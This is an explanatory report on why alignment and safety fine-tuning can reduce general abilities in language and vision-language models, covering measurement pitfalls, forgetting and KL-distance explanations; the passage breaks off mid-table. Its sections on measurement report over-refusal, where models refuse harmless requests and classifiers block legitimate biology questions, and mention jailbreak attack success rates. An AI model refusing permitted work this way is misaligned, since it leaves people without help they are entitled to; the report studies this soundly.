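# Why alignment fine-tuning can impair generalisation in language and vision-language models

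## Alignment fine-tuning and how lost ability is measured

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but has not been trained to be helpful. Alignment fine-tuning is further training that makes the model follow instructions, answer honestly and decline to assist with harm.

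Alignment fine-tuning can weaken abilities that nobody set out to change. Afterwards the model may recall fewer facts, follow formatting instructions less reliably or read images less well. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax, a term from early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Papers on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, often call it the safety tax. Its size depends a good deal on how it is measured, and some apparent losses turn out to come from faults in the test.

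### From base model to aligned model

When given a question, a base model may answer it or may add more questions in the same style, since both continuations are common in its training text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to answer by imitation. Developers collect requests paired with good responses, written by people or another model, and train the model to give those responses a higher probability.

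Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those it had at the start of this stage. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on a fixed set of response pairs, raising the probability of the better response in each pair relative to the worse one, without a reward model.

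Many developers run several of these methods in sequence. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) compared the open OLMo-3 models at four stages of training: as base models, after SFT, after DPO, and after a final round of reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

Safety fine-tuning is the part of alignment fine-tuning that deals with harmful requests. It uses the same methods on different examples. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drew 10,000 examples from a public safety dataset. In SFT, the model learned to imitate refusals written by GPT-4o-mini. In DPO, it learned to prefer each refusal to the most unsafe answer in the dataset. For reasoning models, the training must also cover the reasoning. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) began with SFT on examples that assess a request in writing before refusing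 it, then used reinforcement learning.

A vision-language model (VLM) combines an image encoder with a language model. The encoder is a neural network that divides a picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small connecting network converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model then processes the picture and question as one sequence and answers in text. Vision-language adaptation is the training that joins these parts, typically on captioned images and questions about images. The language model has often had its own alignment fine-tuning before adaptation, so the order of training matters for what it later loses. Current commercial assistants have the same inputs and outputs. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, for example, describes Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as a vision-language model that takes in text and images and produces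 text.

Papers on VLMs also use "alignment" to mean matching image features to text features, so that a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" have similar representations inside the network. In this report, the word always refers to behaviour.

### Three kinds of generalisation

A fine-tuning set covers a tiny part of what people later ask of a model, and performance outside that part can fall in different ways.

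A model may get worse at tasks the training did not include. After Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on their refusal data, the model's score on IFEval fell from 67.28 to 41.22. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as word limits, and none of the refusal data concerned word limits.

A fine-tuned model may also cope less well with shifted inputs, where the task stays the same but the wording, spelling or style changes. On AdvGLUE, which tests this with sentences altered to mislead a model, the score fell from 46.30 to 33.17 after the same training. The score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, barely changed (22.90 before, 23.57 after), but it was already slightly below the 25 expected from guessing among four options, so it could not have fallen much.

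For VLMs, generalisation also includes transfer between modalities. Safety training on text alone may not carry over to harmful requests that appear in images, and it may also make the model worse at reading harmless charts.

### The alignment tax as a number

Sun and colleagues define the tax as a difference between two scores on the same tests:

Δ = Φ(θ_before; D) − Φ(θ_after; D)

Here θ stands for the model's weights before and after alignment, D for a fixed suite of general tests, and Φ for the score on that suite. Suppose a model scores 70 on factual questions, 60 on mathematics and 50 on following instructions, an average of 60. After safety fine-tuning it scores 69, 58 and 41, an average of 56. The alignment tax is 4 points, and three-quarters of it comes from the lower score on following instructions.

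A negative alignment tax means that alignment improved the score. *SAVeR²* (Sun and colleagues) sets negative values to zero, so only losses count. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) keeps them because alignment can improve capabilities. The choice changes the average: if one model loses 3 points and another gains 3, the average tax is zero with the sign kept, but 1.5 points with the gain set to zero.

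The measured loss also depends on the starting model. Sun, Zhang and colleagues write their formula for a pretrained model, but their experiments start from "Instruct" versions of Llama and Qwen, which had already gone through general alignment fine-tuning. Their figures therefore measure the effect of additional safety training and exclude any losses or gains from earlier stages. If the base model behind the invented example had averaged 55, the finished model would show a tax of 4 points against its instruction-tuned parent and a gain of 1 against the base. Both figures are correct, but the second needs more careful interpretation because a base model may have learned an answer and still fail to give it in the form a test expects.

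Some papers use the term "safety tax" for quantities that can't be treated as a drop in test scores. Zahraei and colleagues apply it to extra refusals. The instruction-tuned models in their study refused 23.9% of sensitive survey questions and 12.4% of benign ones, and they report the difference of 11.5 points as the tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes both lost capability and the difficulty of implementing a safety method.

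### Comparing methods at equal safety

Skipping safety training avoids the tax, and a method that barely changes the model is close to skipping it, so a comparison of methods must also measure safety. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully; lower is safer. Some tests instead report a defence score, where higher is safer. Sun, Zhang and colleagues use StrongReject to give a defence score against two kinds of jailbreak (prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a refusal).

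Their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct show why both measures are necessary. MMLU is a broad test of school and university subjects, and the table's last column averages their six general tests.

| Version of the model | StrongReject (higher is safer) | MMLU | IFEval | Average of six general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 56.59 | 71.07 | 67.28 | 49.3 |
| DPO on safety data | 97.66 | 66.21 | 41.22 | 40.4 |
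| DPO on safety data mixed with general data | 57.28 | 71.36 | 64.51 | 50.0 |

When general data is mixed in, the loss of about nine points in the last column disappears, but the model also remains almost exactly as easy to attack as before. The comparison is therefore no evidence that general data would protect ability in a model that had become safe.

Canale treats the tax as a loss of capability "measured at a fixed safety level". The safety target limits both harmful answers and refusals of benign prompts, so a model cannot pass by refusing everything. In practice, one can train models with each method on increasing amounts of safety data, record their safety and ability each time, and compare ability at the same level of safety. A method's tax cannot be measured at a safety level it never reaches.

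Two models can be equally safe on one test but not on another. Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen models with their own method. The I-GCG attack had similar success rates against both, 26% and 24%, but their StrongReject scores were 87.37 and 72.64. Later training unrelated to safety can also make a model less safe. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, picked because they conflicted least with safety, still left attack success rates above 52%. Anyone who tries to restore lost ability with more training should measure safety again afterwards.

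Combined scores make lost ability harder to see. Sun, Zhang and colleagues report an "average gain" of 20.19% for Llama after plain SFT, which is the mean percentage change over ten tests, four of them safety tests. One safety score, the refusal rate on toxic prompts from WildChat, rose from 15.8 to 50.0, which alone accounts for more than the whole average gain. IFEval fell by ten points in the same run. Sun, Zhang and colleagues advise readers to consult the individual scores. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) also argue for reporting capability and robustness separately in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies.

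### What can distort the score

Most ability tests give no credit for a refusal, even when the model knows the answer. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 201 models on obscure facts. Li treats the results for heavily safety-tuned models as lower bounds on what those models know, because refusals can hide tens of percentage points of knowledge.

Leaving refusals out of the calculation causes a different error, because a model can then raise its accuracy by skipping difficult questions. The vision-language benchmark *JMed48k* (2026) counts refusals as wrong for this reason. Whether refusals are counted can reverse a finding. Zahraei and colleagues scored models from 0 to 1 by how closely their answers matched human survey responses. Between SFT and the final stage, OLMo-32B's refusals of sensitive questions rose from 9.3% to 35.7%, while its score on the questions it did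 answer rose from 0.599 to 0.667. If each refusal counts as zero, the score falls instead, from about 0.54 to 0.43. Studies that report the refusal rate alongside both versions of the score let readers see whether a change comes from the model's refusals or from its answers.

Some refusals come from classifiers, separate systems that screen requests, rather than from the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on the hardest GPQA questions when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered whatever Fable refused, and 55.56% when the evaluator, Vals AI, counted refusals as failures. Classifiers produced those refusals, so the gap of nearly 38 points does not measure the effect of fine-tuning on Fable. The higher figure is not a clean measure of Fable either, since Opus supplied some of the answers. Such effects are concentrated in sensitive subjects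 and can be hidden by an average. For a later version, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that counting tasks with outside help as failures cut the score on one test, SRE Bench, from 22.90% to 10.69%, but lowered the overall index only from 67.87% to 66.85%.

**Unreadable answers.** Many tests use a simple program to extract the answer from a model's response, often by looking for a set pattern. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that such a program could not extract 47.4% of the answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama-3 model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 16.1% for the 8-billion-parameter version. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest of linguistics puzzles, better extraction raised a Claude Opus model's score from 61.0 to 75.1 with no change to the model. Since alignment fine-tuning changes how a model lays out its answers, it can raise or lower the model's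 score without changing its knowledge. Papers also differ in how they score unreadable answers. *JMed48k* marks them wrong, while *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) excludes them.

**Token limits.** Evaluators cap the length of a response to save time and money. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a reasoning model scores zero if it hits the cap before it states an answer, even if its reasoning was sound. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), lowering the cap on one Qwen model from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048 cut off 93.3% of its attempts and reduced its average accuracy from 62.4% to 31.9%. Versions trained to reason more briefly kept 61.0% and 62.3% at about the same length, so the drop came from cutting responses off rather than from using fewer tokens.

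A limit on response length can make a model appear to generalise poorly. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) gave GPT-4o logic problems with familiar and unfamiliar operators. With a limit of 256 tokens, it scored 98% on a familiar operator and 44% on an unfamiliar one, because unfamiliar operators led to longer responses that the limit cut off. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, its score on the unfamiliar operator rose to 100%. Safety training that lengthens a model's reasoning could likewise appear to impair generalisation when responses are capped.

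Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *aiXamine* (2025) gives the example "how to kill a Python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. General test suites contain few requests like this, so a model can start refusing them and become much less useful without its score falling. XSTest includes both unsafe requests and safe ones that look similar, but Sun, Zhang and colleagues used only the unsafe requests and scored models by how often they refused, so a model that refused everything would have received a perfect score.

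Measured over-refusal also depends on the subject of the prompts. Anthropic reports very low over-refusal for Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias, but says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it expected its classifiers to block many legitimate biology questions.

### Four views of the loss

Even after accounting for these distortions, researchers disagree about what the remaining loss consists of and what causes it. One view is that alignment training overwrites abilities because teaching new behaviour changes weights that older skills depend on. Another is that the loss comes from unfamiliar training data, because responses unlike those the model would write itself force larger changes than the new behaviour requires. A third is that mainly small models lose ability, while large ones lose little and may generalise better after alignment. A fourth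 is that models stay mostly accurate and mainly lose variety in their answers.

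## The view that alignment training overwrites existing abilities

One explanation of the alignment tax is that it is a form of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network that learns a new task loses some of its ability at an earlier one. Researchers studied this problem long before chatbots existed. It can happen in a language model because many of the weights that help it with one task also help it with others. For example, training that adjusts these weights to make the model refuse harmful requests can make its French translations worse.

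Supporters of this explanation differ in how strongly they state it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance that safety fine-tuning "inevitably" causes. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) traces the loss to the safety gradient, the signal that safety training uses to change the weights. Sun, Zhang and colleagues more cautiously treat interference between old and new learning as one important cause among several. The other causes they mention are the choice of data, badly calibrated refusals and sensitive benchmarks.

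### The first reports of a tax

The idea of a tax appears in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an Anthropic paper by Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021). They raised the concern that aligned models might be weaker than "raw or unaligned models", and tested it with two mild interventions. The first was a long prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. The second, context distillation, fine-tuned the model to reproduce, without the prompt, the output probabilities it had given with the prompt.

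Both interventions slightly reduced performance on Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The prompt made the smaller models noticeably worse on two tests of Python programming, but it made the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, somewhat better.

These results don't support the overwriting explanation, although later papers often cite them as its starting point. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so when a prompt makes a model do worse, nothing has been overwritten. Askell and colleagues suggested that the prompt confused the small models. They also found that formatting details changed the Lambada score much more than the prompt did, and warned that stronger alignment methods might still make models perform worse.

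OpenAI reported such a loss a few months later in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The company had turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT using SFT on about 13,000 prompts and then RLHF on about 31,000. Human raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, but RLHF alone had lowered the model's scores on several older tests of reading, translation and common sense. The table shows the results for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few solved examples.

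| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading, F1) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic, F1) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag (common sense, % correct) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, and BLEU does something similar for translations. Both can penalise a correct answer for being longer than the reference, and RLHF may well have made answers longer. HellaSwag avoids this problem because it compares the probabilities the model assigns to fixed options. The HellaSwag score fell by only three points, so some of the much larger drop on SQuADv2 may reflect a change in style.

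The last column shows the remedy OpenAI adopted. At each update, Ouyang and colleagues computed one gradient from the human-preference reward and another from ordinary text prediction on GPT-3's pretraining data. They multiplied the second by 27.8 and added it to the first. Including the second gradient doubled the training time but hardly changed how much people liked the responses.

The recovery was less complete when the prompt contained no solved examples. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.53, the model after plain RLHF scored 13.08, and the model with pretraining data mixed in scored 15.23. A model trained with SFT alone scored 15.79, which suggests that reinforcement learning was not the main cause of this loss.

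OpenAI also tried a simpler remedy, a stronger KL penalty. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a penalty 100 times the usual strength did not fully restore the reading scores, and it sharply reduced the reward. This is probably because the penalty compares the old and new models only on responses to the training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers, so it puts little direct constraint on how the model handles SQuADv2 passages. Pretraining data covers a much wider range of text.

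### How a safety update can raise the general loss

A short calculation shows how two goals can compete for the same weights. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient of a loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. To lower the safety loss, each training step moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction to the safety gradient:

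θ_new = θ − η g_safety

Here η is the step size and θ, as before, the weights. The step also changes the general loss, which measures how well the model does at everything else. If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion (a straight-line approximation) gives the size of that change:

L_general(θ_new) − L_general(θ) ≈ −η (g_general · g_safety)

The dot in the brackets is a dot product, which is the sum of the products of the two gradients' matching entries. If it is negative, the two gradients conflict and the safety step raises the general loss. If it is positive, the safety step improves general ability as well. If it is zero, the general loss stays the same to first order.

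A model with only two weights might have a general gradient of (1, 0) and a safety gradient of (−0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 1 × (−0.6) + 0 × 0.8 = −0.6. A training step on the safety loss, with a step size of 0.1, lowers that loss by 0.1 and raises the general loss by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06.

The example also shows why OpenAI's remedy helped. Mixing in general data adds a multiple of the general gradient to the step. The table shows the effect of different multiples, with the same gradients and step size.

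| Multiple of the general gradient added | Change in safety loss | Change in general loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (safety data only) | −0.100 | +0.060 |
| 0.6 | −0.064 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.040 | −0.040 |

With enough general data, the general loss falls during safety training, but the conflict remains. A step on general data alone, with a multiple of 1, would have lowered the general loss by 0.1, so including the safety gradient makes the reduction 0.06 smaller, as before. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues define the tax of a single training step this way, as its shortfall from a step that contains only reasoning data.

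Safety training does not necessarily impair general ability. The step in the middle row of the table lowers the safety loss without changing the general loss, and a real model, with billions of weights, has many more directions in which such a step might be found. In so many dimensions, two unrelated gradients would be almost perpendicular, with a dot product close to zero. A substantial first-order increase in the general loss therefore requires the two sets of data to conflict systematically. For instance, training on safety examples that always open with an apology makes the openings of ordinary answers less probable. Gradient-projection methods remove the conflicting part of the safety gradient, and their success in preserving ability is some evidence that such conflicts occur in practice.

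The straight-line approximation also leaves out the curvature of the loss. Pretraining ends near a low point of the pretraining loss, where the gradient, and therefore the first-order term, is small. The loss curves upwards around that point, so moving the weights in almost any direction raises it, and the rise grows with the square of the distance. If the curvature is 1, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.005 to the loss, and moving it by 1 adds 0.5, a hundred times as much.

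On this account, longer training should do more damage, and there is some sign of this in the InstructGPT experiments. When Ouyang and colleagues trained their smallest model for twice the usual time, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below, even though the training included pretraining data.

### Reward against ability in a small model

The most thorough early study of the trade-off is *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* by Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024). Most of its experiments used OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, partly because its pretraining data is public. The model first trained on a set of chatbot conversations to learn to follow instructions, then went through ten rounds of rejection sampling, a simple form of RLHF. In each round, the model wrote 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best response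 for each, and the language model trained on those responses.

Lin and colleagues tested three kinds of ability:

- reading comprehension, with SQuAD and DROP
- translation from French to English
- common sense, with four sets of multiple-choice questions (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, RACE and PIQA)

Their baseline was the instruction-tuned model from which RLHF began.

As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse, while common sense improved at first and then declined. In the plots, translation scores span more than 20 BLEU points, reading comprehension about six F1 points and common sense only about one percentage point. The small change in common sense fits the pattern in InstructGPT, where the multiple-choice test also changed least. Reading comprehension started at an F1 score of only about 17, so the model rarely gave the expected short answer even before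 RLHF. That makes it hard to say how much of the later fall was a loss of comprehension.

Lin and colleagues then compared several remedies: stopping training early, penalising changes to the weights, training only a small set of added weights (LoRA), and penalising changes to the model's outputs. All of these reduced the tax, but they also reduced the reward. This is what one would expect if the two goals compete. A remedy that keeps the weights near their old values protects old abilities but also limits new learning.

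Lin and colleagues also tried replay, OpenAI's remedy of mixing in pretraining data. The largest amount they used was four times the size of the RLHF data. This was about 1.6 billion tokens, just over a thousandth of OpenLLaMA's 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens. Replay did better than the best alternative on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. They suspect that such a small sample covers some abilities poorly.

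The best trade-off came from model averaging, which needs no further training. One takes the model from before RLHF and the model from after it, and averages each weight:

θ_average = (1 − α) θ_before + α θ_after

If a weight was 0.50 before RLHF and 0.60 afterwards, averaging the two values with α = 0.5 gives 0.55. At almost every level of reward, averaging preserved more ability than the other remedies. It usually lowered the reward somewhat too, but Lin and colleagues report that a ratio of 0.2 reduced the alignment tax without hurting alignment.

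Their explanation for this starts from a simplified model of classification. Two networks that have learned similar tasks may rely on different features of the input, each of which sometimes fails. Averaging the networks combines their features, and a larger, more varied set is less likely to fail all at once. In the simplified model, a network's accuracy rises with a quantity that depends on how many features it uses. If the two networks have no features in common, averaging multiplies that quantity by √2 (about 1.41). Averaging brings no gain if the networks use exactly the same features, or if the tasks have nothing in common, because features useful for one task are then useless for the other.

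This simplified model has one layer, while a language model has many, so the theory is more an analogy than a proof. Lin and colleagues could still test its prediction that averaging should help most in the early layers. The reasoning is that those layers deal with basic properties of words, which are useful for translation, reading and scoring well on a reward model.

To check, they divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging the first eight layers improved both reading comprehension and reward. The same thing happened with DPO and with PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm used for InstructGPT.

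This result is hard to reconcile with the strict version of the overwriting view. If every change to the weights improved alignment by reducing some ability, undoing a change could never improve both. At least some of RLHF's changes to the early layers seem to have helped neither. Part of the alignment tax in this model was therefore avoidable damage, and only the rest can reflect a real trade-off between alignment and ability.

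Lin and colleagues used the finding to build a layer-by-layer version of their method, heterogeneous model averaging. It gives each block its own ratio and keeps the mean of the ratios fixed. They collected about 2,000 high-reward responses from the model after RLHF and searched for the ratios that made those responses most probable. Three blocks worked better than six or nine. With more blocks, the reward went up but reading comprehension went down, probably because the ratios overfitted to the reward.

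The method also gave small improvements on two released 7-billion-parameter models. For Zephyr-7B-β, which had been trained with DPO, reading comprehension rose from 37.47 to 38.93 and translation from 36.55 to 37.23. Its win rate against GPT-4, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 8.10% to 9.32%. Lin and colleagues say that their method does not eliminate the tax.

### The safety tax in reasoning models

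Reasoning models are a stronger example. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) coined the term "safety tax" in *Safety Tax*. They studied three open models with 32 billion parameters each (s1.1-32B, LIMO-32B and a DeepSeek model), which other groups had made by training the same Qwen model to reason. They then fine-tuned all the weights of each model on 1,000 safety examples for five epochs.

They compared two safety datasets. In DirectRefusal, every example has the same chain of reasoning, "I should not answer this question!", and then a refusal. SafeChain's examples contain long reasoning about why a request is harmful, and then a refusal. The table shows each model's accuracy on GPQA, followed by the percentage of 1,000 harmful prompts that it answered harmfully.

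| Version | s1.1-32B | DeepSeek-32B | LIMO-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.40 / 16.70 | 40.40 / 16.70 | 40.40 / 16.70 |
| After reasoning training | 58.59 / 60.40 | 55.56 / 50.70 | 49.49 / 29.50 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 35.35 / 0.80 | 40.40 / 6.30 | 34.85 / 1.20 |
| Then SafeChain | 51.52 / 30.80 | 54.55 / 42.10 | 41.41 / 30.50 |

Reasoning training made the models better at science questions but much less safe, although nobody had intended to weaken their refusals. Safety training with DirectRefusal then made them safe again but removed all the improvement on the science benchmark GPQA. These losses in both directions are good evidence for the overwriting view.

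For s1.1-32B, Huang and colleagues also report results on two mathematics tests, AIME 2024 and MATH500. The model's average accuracy across these and GPQA was 63.40% before safety training, 56.31% after SafeChain and 32.49% after DirectRefusal. The DirectRefusal average is below the 40.76% that the Qwen model scored without any reasoning training. On MATH500 alone, DirectRefusal reduced accuracy from 91.60% to 48.80%.

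Some results fit this view less well. LIMO-32B lost eight points on GPQA after training on SafeChain and became no safer, while DeepSeek-32B lost only one point after training on the same data. Huang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-32B's loss was small because the SafeChain examples came from a related DeepSeek model and so resembled what DeepSeek-32B would have written itself. This idea has led other researchers to rewrite safety data. However, DeepSeek-32B also improved the least of the models that became safer, so the results don't compare the two datasets at equal safety.

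DirectRefusal also contains only very short chains of reasoning, and a model that has learned to reason in six words will do badly at contest mathematics even if it still knows the mathematics. Huang and colleagues do not report how long the models reasoned on the ability tests, so their results don't show whether the models lost the skill or learned to stop reasoning early. Short reasoning may not be harmful in itself. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a later study in which shorter reasoning in the safety data gave a better trade-off.

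Newer models have also shown large losses. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested R2D, a method that trains a model to reason about safety, on Qwen3-8B. The model's average on four reasoning tests fell from 81.28% to 61.43%. Two methods that the paper introduced made the model safer than R2D did and left its average at 79.89% and 80.78%. This suggests that most of the 20-point loss under R2D came from how it trained the model.

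### Small models and a separate last step

The main objection to this evidence is that the experiments don't resemble how leading developers train their models. OpenLLaMA-3B is very small by current standards, and larger models may lose less of their ability. The experiments also apply safety training as a separate last step, often with no general data. Fine-tuning a reasoning model on 1,000 refusals and nothing else is likely to cause catastrophic forgetting.

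Developers can avoid that recipe. Huang and colleagues modelled their procedure on DeepSeek-R1, which also had a late stage of training for helpfulness and harmlessness. But DeepSeek's report, which they quote, describes that stage as also improving the model's reasoning. Huang and colleagues left out the reasoning part and call their version simplified. They also used only SFT, and say that their findings might not carry over to reinforcement learning. Developers can also start alignment much earlier. *Alignment Pretraining* added synthetic examples of good AI behaviour to the pretraining data and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

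One good reply is that the alignment tax has appeared in a large commercial model. Plain RLHF lowered the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's score on SQuADv2 by nearly 18 points, compared with 10 for the 6-billion-parameter version. OpenAI removed most of the loss by mixing in general data, but it had to know about the loss and pay for the extra training. Mixing can also hide a conflict between gradients without removing it, as the two-weight example shows.

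The other reply is that many people adapt released models the way these experiments do. The groups that made s1.1-32B and LIMO-32B trained an open model to reason, which weakened its existing safety training. Anyone who wants to offer such a model to the public has to add safety training as a separate last step. They usually can't copy OpenAI's remedy exactly, because the pretraining data of most models is not public, as Lin and colleagues point out. For these users, a few passes of SFT on a small safety dataset is a realistic procedure, so the losses that Huang and colleagues measured are a realistic risk.

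## The view that unfamiliar training data causes the loss

Some researchers think the alignment tax comes from training a model to reproduce text it would almost never have written, and has little to do with refusal itself. They expect that training on chemistry answers in an equally unfamiliar style would do similar harm. Huang and colleagues offered an early version of this idea, suggesting that DeepSeek-32B lost little because its safety examples came from a related model.

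The way SFT updates a model makes this view plausible. SFT pushes up the score the network gives each token in an example. The size of the push is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave the token, so it is 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and 0.99 for one with a probability of 0.01. A refusal in the model's own style consists mostly of likely tokens, so training changes little apart from the decision to refuse. A refusal in another style contains unlikely tokens throughout, so the model also has to learn wording, layout and habits of reasoning that are unrelated to safety.

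### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

The main evidence comes from experiments unrelated to safety. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on three new tasks for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct: mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT models imitated correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. The reinforcement-learning models wrote their own answers and received a reward for correct ones, with no KL penalty. A fourth experiment taught a robot-control model to pick up a can.

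Because a model can always forget less by learning less, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs that reinforcement learning and SFT could reach between accuracy on a new task and scores on six general tests, including MMLU and IFEval. As accuracy on the new task rose, the general scores hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT. They fell most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains in accuracy came with large drops in the general scores. On the chemistry task, SFT models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all showed the same trade-off.

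Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets. This took hundreds of training runs per method, so they used a very small network. They trained it to classify pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. For the digits, any answer of the right parity counted as correct, so "0" and "8" were both right for a picture of a 4. The network could therefore score 100% in many different ways. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

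The best predictor was the KL divergence between the starting model and the fine-tuned model, measured on the new task. A curve based on it explained 96% of the variance in forgetting, regardless of the training method or labels. In the language-model experiments, it explained 71%. The prediction requires no data from the old tasks, which is useful because nobody can list everything a language model could do before fine-tuning.

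The distance the weights had moved was a much poorer predictor, with an R² of 0.58 at best. This counts against the simplest form of the overwriting view, in which damage grows with that distance. It doesn't refute the idea of conflicting gradients, because in the small network, the training steps that changed the KL divergence most also tended to point in the direction that raised the loss on clothing.

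### A worked example

KL divergence depends on which model comes first. The forgetting result uses KL(start‖tuned), which averages over the answers the starting model would give and is large when fine-tuning has made those answers improbable. The theory in the same paper uses KL(tuned‖start), which averages over the tuned model's answers and is large when the starting model would rarely have given them. In the small network, KL(tuned‖start) predicted forgetting almost as well (R² = 0.93).

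Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B. The table shows the starting model and two ways of making it perfect.

| | Starting model | Reweighted towards any right answer | Trained on labels that always say B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (right) | 0.6 | 0.857 | 0 |
| Probability of B (right) | 0.1 | 0.143 | 1 |
| Probability of a wrong answer | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 100% | 100% |
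| KL(tuned‖start), in nats | 0 | 0.36 | 2.30 |

A nat is the unit of KL divergence when one uses natural logarithms. The two distances are:

0.857 ln(0.857 / 0.6) + 0.143 ln(0.143 / 0.1) ≈ 0.36

1 × ln(1 / 0.1) ≈ 2.30

Both tuned models answer perfectly, but the one that imitates the labels has moved more than six times as far. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, prove a general rule that explains the difference. If the starting model gives an acceptable answer with probability α, any model that gives only acceptable answers lies at this distance from it:

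KL(tuned‖start) = −ln α + KL(tuned‖reweighted)

Here α is 0.7, so every perfect model must move at least −ln 0.7 = 0.357 nats. The remaining 1.946 nats in the last column come from the labeller's preference for B, which did not improve accuracy.

In the other direction, KL(start‖tuned), both distances are infinite, because the tuned models give zero probability to wrong answers that the starting model sometimes gave. In real models, these probabilities never reach exactly zero. If both tuned models still give wrong answers 1% of the time, and the model trained on B also gives answer A 1% of the time, the distances are 0.78 and 3.25 nats, which is the same order as before.

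SFT does not necessarily move the model far. If every label were A, SFT would move it only 0.51 nats. But a person or another model usually writes the labels without information about which correct answer the model being trained is already most likely to give.

### Why a model's own answers keep it close

Reinforcement learning starts from what the model already does. In ten attempts at the question above, the model would say A about six times and B about once. Training reinforces whichever right answers the model produces, without pushing it specifically towards B. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting with rewards of 0 or 1, this process ends at the model closest to the starting one among those that always earn full reward. They call this preference for the nearest solution "RL's Razor". They acknowledge that neural networks do not meet all the conditions of the proof,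 so it explains a tendency but does not guarantee that a real language model will follow it.

They also tested whether closeness, rather than some other feature of reinforcement learning, protects old abilities. In the small network, where the closest perfect set of labels can be calculated, SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off.

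Another experiment, on the chemistry task, tested whether the benefit came from learning from mistakes, since reinforcement learning usually makes wrong answers less likely while SFT doesn't use them. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as the full method. An offline method that used both right and wrong answers from other sources caused about as much forgetting as SFT, so the benefit came from training on the model's own answers.

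### When the model's own text still does damage

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that SFT on the starting model's own correct answers, collected once, often failed to prevent the loss, even though these answers are the ideal target according to the rule above. The paper trained small Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and measured the average drop on the others, including two safety tests. The table gives the drops in percentage points for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle.

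| Training | Trained on IFEval | Trained on MMLU | Trained on Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers from a 70-billion-parameter model | 26.2 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
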